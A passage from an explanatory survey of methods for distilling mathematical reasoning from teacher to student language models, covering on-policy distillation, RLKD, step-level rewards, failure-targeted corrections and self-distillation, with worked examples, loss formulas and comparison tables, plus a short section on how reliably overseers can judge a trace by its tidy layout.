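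Stronger students gain more from traces on hard problems. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 44.2 percent on MATH after training on traces and 10.4 percent after training on answers alone. A skeptic can reply that Qwen models have already learned a lot of mathematics before distillation.

Neither *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* nor the OpenThoughts comparison grades individual steps. This is the skeptic's best argument, but it doesn't show that students learn only a template. Knowing when to drop an approach, or how to continue for thousands of tokens without losing track of the problem, is a mathematical skill even if the student already knew every formula it uses. A student could gain that skill and still make many mistakes within single steps.

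### What this means for reading traces

People who oversee a model by reading its traces want to know whether the steps are sound and whether they produced the answer. A fluent layout is weak evidence of either, because SFT trains the student to reproduce the layout on every example, even when the student can't do the mathematics.

Suppose that 70 percent of a student's traces are sound. If 99 percent of the sound traces look orderly and 95 percent of the unsound ones do too, then the chance that an orderly trace is sound is

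$$\frac{0.70 \times 0.99}{0.70 \times 0.99 + 0.30 \times 0.95} \approx 0.71$$

The tidy layout has raised the reader's confidence from 70 to 71 percent. The reader would learn much more by recalculating a few of the steps.

Solutions that show signs of careful thought can even be wrong more often. Zhu and colleagues had a model sort 1,500 solutions from each of two distilled students by whether they visibly revised an earlier step. Solutions with a revision were correct 33 percent of the time for one student and 36 percent for the other, while those without one were correct about 82 percent of the time. The students probably revised more often on problems they found hard, so the revisions may not have caused the errors. Even so, a visible revision in these students' work was a reason to check the answer.

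Even if every written step is correct, the student may not have used those steps to reach the answer. An overseer who can edit the trace can test this by changing a number that later steps depend on. In the pencil problem, the overseer could replace 864 with 844 and let the student continue. If the student then gets 827, it is using the written product. If it points out the error and returns to 864, its checking works, at least in this case. If it writes 844 − 17 = 847 without comment, the answer probably did not come from the written steps.

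## Training methods meant to preserve the reasoning

Researchers have tried to preserve more of the reasoning than SFT does by letting the student write its own solutions, rewarding whole steps instead of tokens, or building the training text around mistakes the student makes. Giving key tokens extra weight, as EDIT does, and using a calculator are narrower fixes.

### Letting the student write

On-policy distillation trains the student to continue from its own text. The student generates a solution, the teacher computes next-token probabilities at each position in it, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

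*On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023) introduced this as part of a broader method called generalized knowledge distillation. The usual measure of the gap between the two models is now the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, as in *Muted Distillation* (2026):

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_S}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\sum_{v} p_S(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log \frac{p_S(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{p_T(v \mid x, y_{<t})}\right]$$

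Here *y* is a response of *n* tokens that the student wrote to question *x*, *v* runs over every possible next token, and *p*_S and *p*_T are the student's and teacher's probabilities.

Suppose the student has written "24 × 36 = 8" in the pencil problem. For the next digit, it assigns a probability of 0.6 to "4" and 0.4 to "6", while the teacher assigns 0.01 and 0.99. The divergence at this position is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.01) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.99), or about 2.09 nats.

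Summing over the whole vocabulary takes a lot of memory, so many researchers score only the token the student wrote, by log *p*_T − log *p*_S. A "4" scores −4.09, so training makes it less likely, and a "6" scores +0.91. The average score, weighted by how often the student writes each digit, is −2.09, which is the negative of the divergence. *Transfer-Stratified On-Policy Distillation for RL-Improved Reasoning Teachers* (2026) proves that this shortcut also gives the right gradient on average. The one extra term in the derivative vanishes because the student's probabilities add up to 1. As a compromise, *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) uses the 16 tokens the student considers most likely.

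The teacher's score depends on the text so far, even if that text is wrong. Once the student has written 844 and continues with "844 − 17 =", a good teacher may well give 827 a high score too. The two models then agree, so training changes almost nothing at that step. *Reward-Aligned Reweighting for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that these scores express the teacher's local preference, not a verified result. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) argues that researchers must check how reliable the teacher's scores are on text the student wrote. *When to Follow the Teacher* (2026) proposes giving positive weight to the teacher's tokens that improve the student's expected reward and negative weight to those that reduce it.

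Reverse KL is also slow to teach a step the student almost never writes. *STEPS* (Wang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) compares it with forward KL, which swaps the two models' roles and is closer to what SFT minimizes. In the paper's example, the student gives a token a probability of 0.001 and the teacher gives it 0.2. Forward KL raises the token's logit by 0.199, and reverse KL raises it by only about 0.007. Reverse KL should therefore be better at removing a student's bad habits than at teaching it new steps.

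In a 2023 test on GSM8K, the teacher, a FLAN T5-Large model trained on that dataset, scored 20.5 percent. The student, the same model without that training, scored 14.4 percent before distillation. The distilled students outscored their teacher, and those trained on-policy did best. Large developers have since adopted on-policy distillation. Wang and colleagues list Alibaba's Qwen3, which used it to train weaker models from stronger ones, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, which combined several specialist models, and Z.ai's GLM-5, which recovered abilities from earlier training stages. The method doesn't fix every fault of distilled students, since those in *Solving Without Stopping* still hadn't learned when to end a response.

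### Rewarding the choice of sub-problem

Xu, Pang and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLKD* that SFT trains the student to memorize the teacher's reasoning as a single sequence, which hides the decisions in it. At each step, the teacher chooses which sub-problem to tackle and then solves it, and a different choice could have led to a different line of reasoning.

A single trace shows only one way the teacher might approach a problem, but a large dataset shows more of the alternatives. If a teacher starts 60 percent of similar problems with algebra and 40 percent with a diagram, a student minimizes its loss by giving those openings probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Supervised fine-tuning on several traces per problem, as Ho and colleagues did, can therefore teach some of the teacher's branching.

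Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite DeepSeek-R1's traces as lists of steps, each with a plan, a sub-problem and its answer. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 93,625 of these lists to do the same conversion. When the student writes a solution, this model converts it, and a second model compares the resulting list with the teacher's, starting at the first step and stopping at the first plan that doesn't match. Each step with a matching plan earns 1 point, halved if the sub-problem differs and halved again if its answer differs.

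| Student's solution to the pencil problem | Likely points |
|---|---|
| 24 × 36 = 864, then 864 − 17 = 847 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| 24 × 36 = 844, then 844 − 17 = 827 | 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 |
| 36 − 17 = 19, then 23 × 36 + 19 = 847 | 0 |

This reward penalizes a wrong intermediate result. But it gives nothing to a sound solution that begins differently from the teacher's, even though the method is meant to teach branching. A separate reward for the right final answer, with the same weight, partly offsets this.

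The training algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning. The student attempts each problem several times, and GRPO raises the probability of attempts whose reward is above the group's average. The table gives average accuracy over repeated runs. GPQA is a test of graduate-level science.

| Model | 2024 AIME | GPQA | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
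| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 10.3 | 27.5 | 56.2 |
| The same with RLKD | 21.0 | 32.7 | 73.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 52.4 | 50.2 | 93.2 |
| The same with GRPO on final answers | 52.3 | 49.8 | 93.7 |
| The same with RLKD | 53.6 | 52.8 | 95.1 |

RLKD added between 1 and 3 points for the student that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1. The gain for the base model was larger, but other groups measured that model at about 69 percent on MATH-500 with a better prompt. Xu and colleagues also report that RLKD beat Qwen's instruction-tuned version on the AIME with about 0.1 percent as much data. That figure includes the 3,200 training problems but not the 93,625 converted traces used for the reward.

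Xu and colleagues compared RLKD directly with SFT, using training problems chosen to be unlike the tests. Scores fell as SFT continued and rose with RLKD. This doesn't isolate the effect of the step reward, because RLKD also rewarded right answers and SFT did not. They also found that R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's solutions to a problem varied less than its teacher's, and that RLKD brought the variation closer to the teacher's. That supports their claim about flattening, although wrong steps can vary as much as right ones.

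### Rewarding one expert step at a time

Reinforcement learning on final answers fails when a problem is so hard that every attempt is wrong. All the attempts then get the same reward, and GRPO has nothing to prefer. Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, get around this by rewarding single steps. They split DeepSeek-R1's numbered solutions into steps. The student sees the problem and the expert's steps so far, thinks in its own words, and then writes the next step. The reward is the similarity between its step and the expert's:

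$$R = \frac{2M}{T}$$

*M* is the amount of matching text and *T* is the combined length of the two steps. A response in the wrong format gets a reward of −1. The student gets no reward for its thoughts, so this reward doesn't encourage it to copy the teacher's "wait" or "let me check".

Text similarity is a poor measure of mathematical correctness. If the expert wrote "24 × 36 = 864" and the program compares single characters, "24 × 36 = 844" scores 0.92, while "36 × 24 = 864", which is correct, scores only 0.69. GRPO reduces the problem because it compares attempts with each other, so an exact match still beats the version with one wrong digit. But a correct step in different words can score lower than a wrong step that looks more like the expert's.

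Deng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a set of 1,000 hard problems. The scores average seven results from four mathematics tests.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 24.6 |
| SFT on R1's traces | 16.6 |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | 24.5 |
| Reward for similarity to the whole solution | 25.9 |
| Reward for each step | 27.6 |
| Reward for each step, then for final answers | 28.3 |

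The step reward beat SFT by 11 points but beat no training by only 3, because SFT made an already competent student 8 points worse. Even that 3-point gain depended on leaving out examples where all the student's attempts earned nearly the same reward. Without this filter, the average was 24.7.

The students also began to mix planning and checking into their solutions. In one example, a model looks for the least positive integer that satisfies 3*x* > 2*x* + 1. It derives *x* > 1, then substitutes 2 and finds that 6 > 5. This is a real calculation rather than a copied check, but to confirm that 2 is the least solution, the model would also have to try 1.

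The method doesn't fix one fault of SFT. Each example starts from the expert's earlier steps, so the student still doesn't practice continuing from its own wrong steps.

### Correcting the student's own failures

A teacher's correction helps little if the student can't follow it, so Zhu and colleagues, in their November 2026 paper, choose corrections to suit the student. The student model first attempts each problem five times, and the researchers measure the share of attempts that are wrong and the share of wrong attempts that give the most common wrong answer.

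| Type of failure | Wrong attempts | Share with the same wrong answer | Correction requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stubborn | at least 60 percent | at least 80 percent | several ways out of the same mistake |
| Inconsistent | at least 60 percent | less than 80 percent | a complete, structured solution |
| Sporadic | some, but under 60 percent | any | the smallest repair at the first error |

If a student answered the pencil problem with 827 four times and 847 once, the failure would be stubborn. The teacher, DeepSeek-V3.2, reads one failed attempt and writes five corrections, keeping the correct beginning of the attempt where there is one. Corrections with wrong final answers are discarded. For each of the others, the method scores a window *W* covering the first eight sentences after the point of correction:

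$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{i \in W} \log p_S(c_i \mid q, p, c_{<i})$$

Here *q* is the problem, *p* is the correct beginning and *c* is the new text. The highest-scoring correction is the one whose opening the student is most likely to have written itself. Later sentences don't count toward the score because they tend to be easy for the student in every candidate.

The next table gives average scores on five tests. All the students trained on the same problems, with one correct solution each.

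| Training text | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's own solution (plain SFT) | 75.9 | 78.1 |
| A random correct correction | 76.6 | 79.0 |
| The correction with the highest score | 79.0 | 80.0 |

This is an unusually fair comparison with SFT, but most of the gain was on easy word problems. On MATH, the hardest of the five tests, the gains were only 1.6 and 0.6 points. Sorting the failures was essential, because badly matched corrections can be worse than none. When the teacher received the same request for every type of failure, Llama averaged 72.9 percent, 3 points below plain SFT.

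In the *InT* method of Yang and colleagues, the student uses a reference solution to replace its own first wrong step, so no stronger model is needed to write the corrections. Yang and colleagues then fine-tune the student on the correct steps and the replacement, and follow this with reinforcement learning on final answers.

Yang and colleagues end the training text at the replacement, leaving out the rest of the successful solution. After fine-tuning on this text, the student solved 202 of 235 problems at least once, compared with 111 when the rest of the solution was included. The researchers suggest that copying a full solution narrows the range of approaches the student tries. The replacements were mostly under 200 tokens, compared with about 7,000 for a full attempt, so the student trained mainly on its own writing.

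After reinforcement learning, the *InT* student averaged 33.7 percent, compared with 28.3 for reinforcement learning alone. These published averages include the reward on the training problems. On the four tests alone, they are 34.9 and 32.0, so the gain is about 3 points instead of 5. A student that first went through SFT on the reference solutions averaged 21.2, below the untrained model's 25.1. But people or Gemini wrote those references as finished solutions, so this is not quite a comparison with SFT on a teacher's reasoning traces.

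### A model as its own teacher

In self-distillation, the teacher is a copy of the student that is given extra information, such as a correct solution. The student writes without this information and learns to match the teacher's probabilities.

*Self-Distillation Zero* (He, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) replaces the correct solution with the student's own attempt and a verdict on its final answer. After a wrong attempt, the method adds "Wait, this response is not correct, let me start over" and has the student continue. After a right one, it has the student rephrase it. It keeps the revisions that end in right answers and fine-tunes the student on 6,000 of them. In a second phase, the student writes a new response. A frozen copy of the student is given the whole response and its verdict, and scores each token by reverse KL.

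The scores below are averages over the six mathematics tests in the paper. SFT used traces from DeepSeek-R1.

| Training | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Olmo-3-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.1 | 44.2 |
| SFT | 49.0 | 44.5 |
| Self-distillation with correct solutions | 50.2 | 45.3 |
| GRPO on final answers | 51.7 | 46.3 |
| SFT on the student's own correct responses | 52.7 | 47.6 |
| Self-Distillation Zero, first phase only | 55.7 | 50.0 |
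| Self-Distillation Zero, both phases | 57.3 | 51.8 |

The full method beat SFT by about 8 points on Qwen and 7 on Olmo. The first phase made responses much longer and filled them with phrases such as "let me start over". In the second phase, these phrases became rarer and responses shrank by about half, but accuracy kept rising. The students evidently didn't need that part of the template to keep their gains.

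The first phase also gives the student practice at judging its work. About half of the initial responses were wrong, so the student has to learn when to say so rather than approve everything. He and colleagues didn't measure that judgment separately. They told Qwen whether its first attempt was right and then asked for a revision, which is easier than having Qwen judge the attempt itself. Revising raised accuracy by 5.0 points after the first phase, compared with 1.1 points before any training.

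### When self-distillation removes useful doubt

Self-distillation can seriously harm models that write long, exploratory traces. He et al. tested the version in which the teacher copy sees a correct solution, and found that training Qwen3-4B this way with its thinking mode on lowered its scores on competition mathematics. They point out that long traces contain false starts and partial corrections that are not really mistakes, so a token-by-token comparison can't easily separate useful exploration from error.

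*Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) reports that this training can suppress the model's expressions of uncertainty. A copy that has seen the solution has little uncertainty to express. The student learns to write with the same confidence, but it doesn't have the solution at test time. The chemistry student model trained on Kimi K3's traces was in a similar position.

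*Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) reports a more direct test. The researchers had each model write 800 traces without expressing uncertainty and then fine-tuned it on them. On the 30-problem 2024 AIME, DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student fell from 50.0 to 30.0 percent, a loss of six problems, and Qwen3-8B-Base fell from 16.7 to 3.3 percent, a loss of four.

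The drop for DeepSeek's student is much larger than the 3-point loss that Li and colleagues found when they deleted sentences with "wait" and similar phrases from training traces. But they left the rest of the teacher's reasoning in place, including changes of direction. A model that has to write a whole trace without expressing doubt may also stop reconsidering its work.

Wang and colleagues saw a similar collapse in Qwen3-8B. Two methods that use self-distillation, SDPO and SRPO, lowered its average score on four mathematics tests and GPQA from 79.0 percent to 64.0 and 70.1 percent, respectively. As training went on, responses got shorter and accuracy fell 18 to 19 points from an early peak.

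STEPS limits where the copy has influence and for how long. An annotator marks the key passages in right responses or the errors in wrong ones, covering at most a quarter of the text. The copy gets a short hint such as "missed case" instead of a solution. Its influence fades to zero by training step 40, after which training uses only GRPO on final answers.

Qwen3-8B averaged 81.5 percent with STEPS, compared with 78.8 for GRPO alone. It averaged 80.7 when it served as its own annotator. On Qwen3-1.7B, marking the errors worked better than marking random passages of the same total length. Keeping the copy's influence at full strength throughout training cut the average from 60.2 to 54.9. The paper compares STEPS with GRPO, not SFT, so it doesn't show how much better STEPS is than ordinary distillation.

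### Evidence about the steps themselves

The main results for all these methods are final-answer scores. None of the comparisons measures the quality of the trained student's steps, so a gain could have come from sounder steps or from better guesses at the answer.

RLKD comes closest, because its reward compares intermediate answers with the teacher's, and this match improved during training. But the student was trained to improve this match, and it could do so by copying the teacher's plans while its calculations stayed wrong. Wang and colleagues measured how much training raised the probability their student assigned to the tokens in key passages. The average gain was 0.145 nats, or about 16 percent, compared with 0.054 nats for GRPO, but a student can assign the right tokens a higher probability and still not generate them.

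Zhu and colleagues checked 50 of their training traces and found that the first error was correctly located in 88 percent. This figure describes the training text, not the student's later work. A before-and-after audit like the one by Jiang and colleagues would be much stronger evidence than another comparison of test scores. It would compare one student trained by SFT with another trained by one of these methods on the same mathematics problems.

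### What each method needs

The methods also differ in what they need from a teacher and how much computing they take.

| Method | From a teacher or dataset | Checkable answers | Main computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SFT | finished traces | only for filtering | training on the traces |
| On-policy distillation | probabilities for the student's tokens | not needed | the student writes and the teacher reads every response |
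| RLKD | finished traces and a trained step converter | needed | several responses per problem, each converted and compared |
| Supervised Reinforcement Learning | solutions with clearly separate steps | only for choosing solutions | several attempts at each step |
| Failure profiling | corrections of failed attempts | needed | five student attempts at every problem |
| *InT* | reference solutions | needed | 32 continuations per replacement, then reinforcement learning |
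| Self-Distillation Zero | none | needed | 49,000 responses for 15,000 problems |
| STEPS | none, though a strong annotator helps | needed | 2.7 percent more time than GRPO when the student annotates |

Standard on-policy distillation has the strictest technical requirements. The teacher and student must share a vocabulary, and the developer must be able to read the teacher's token probabilities. A developer who receives only text from a commercial model can't use this method, but could still use RLKD, Supervised Reinforcement Learning or failure profiling.

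Failure profiling adds computation that is easy to overlook because the final training step is ordinary SFT. Zhu and colleagues' student generated almost 2 million attempts at an initial set of about 395,000 problems before training began. Self-Distillation Zero needed fewer responses than GRPO (49,000 versus 60,000), but its responses were longer, so it used at most 225 million tokens in total, compared with about 222 million for GRPO.

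Most of these methods need answers that can be checked, which limits them to problems with a single short result. This makes them of little use for proofs, where the steps are the answer. On-policy distillation can train on proofs, but it is limited by how well the teacher can judge the next token when the student's argument may already contain a mistake.
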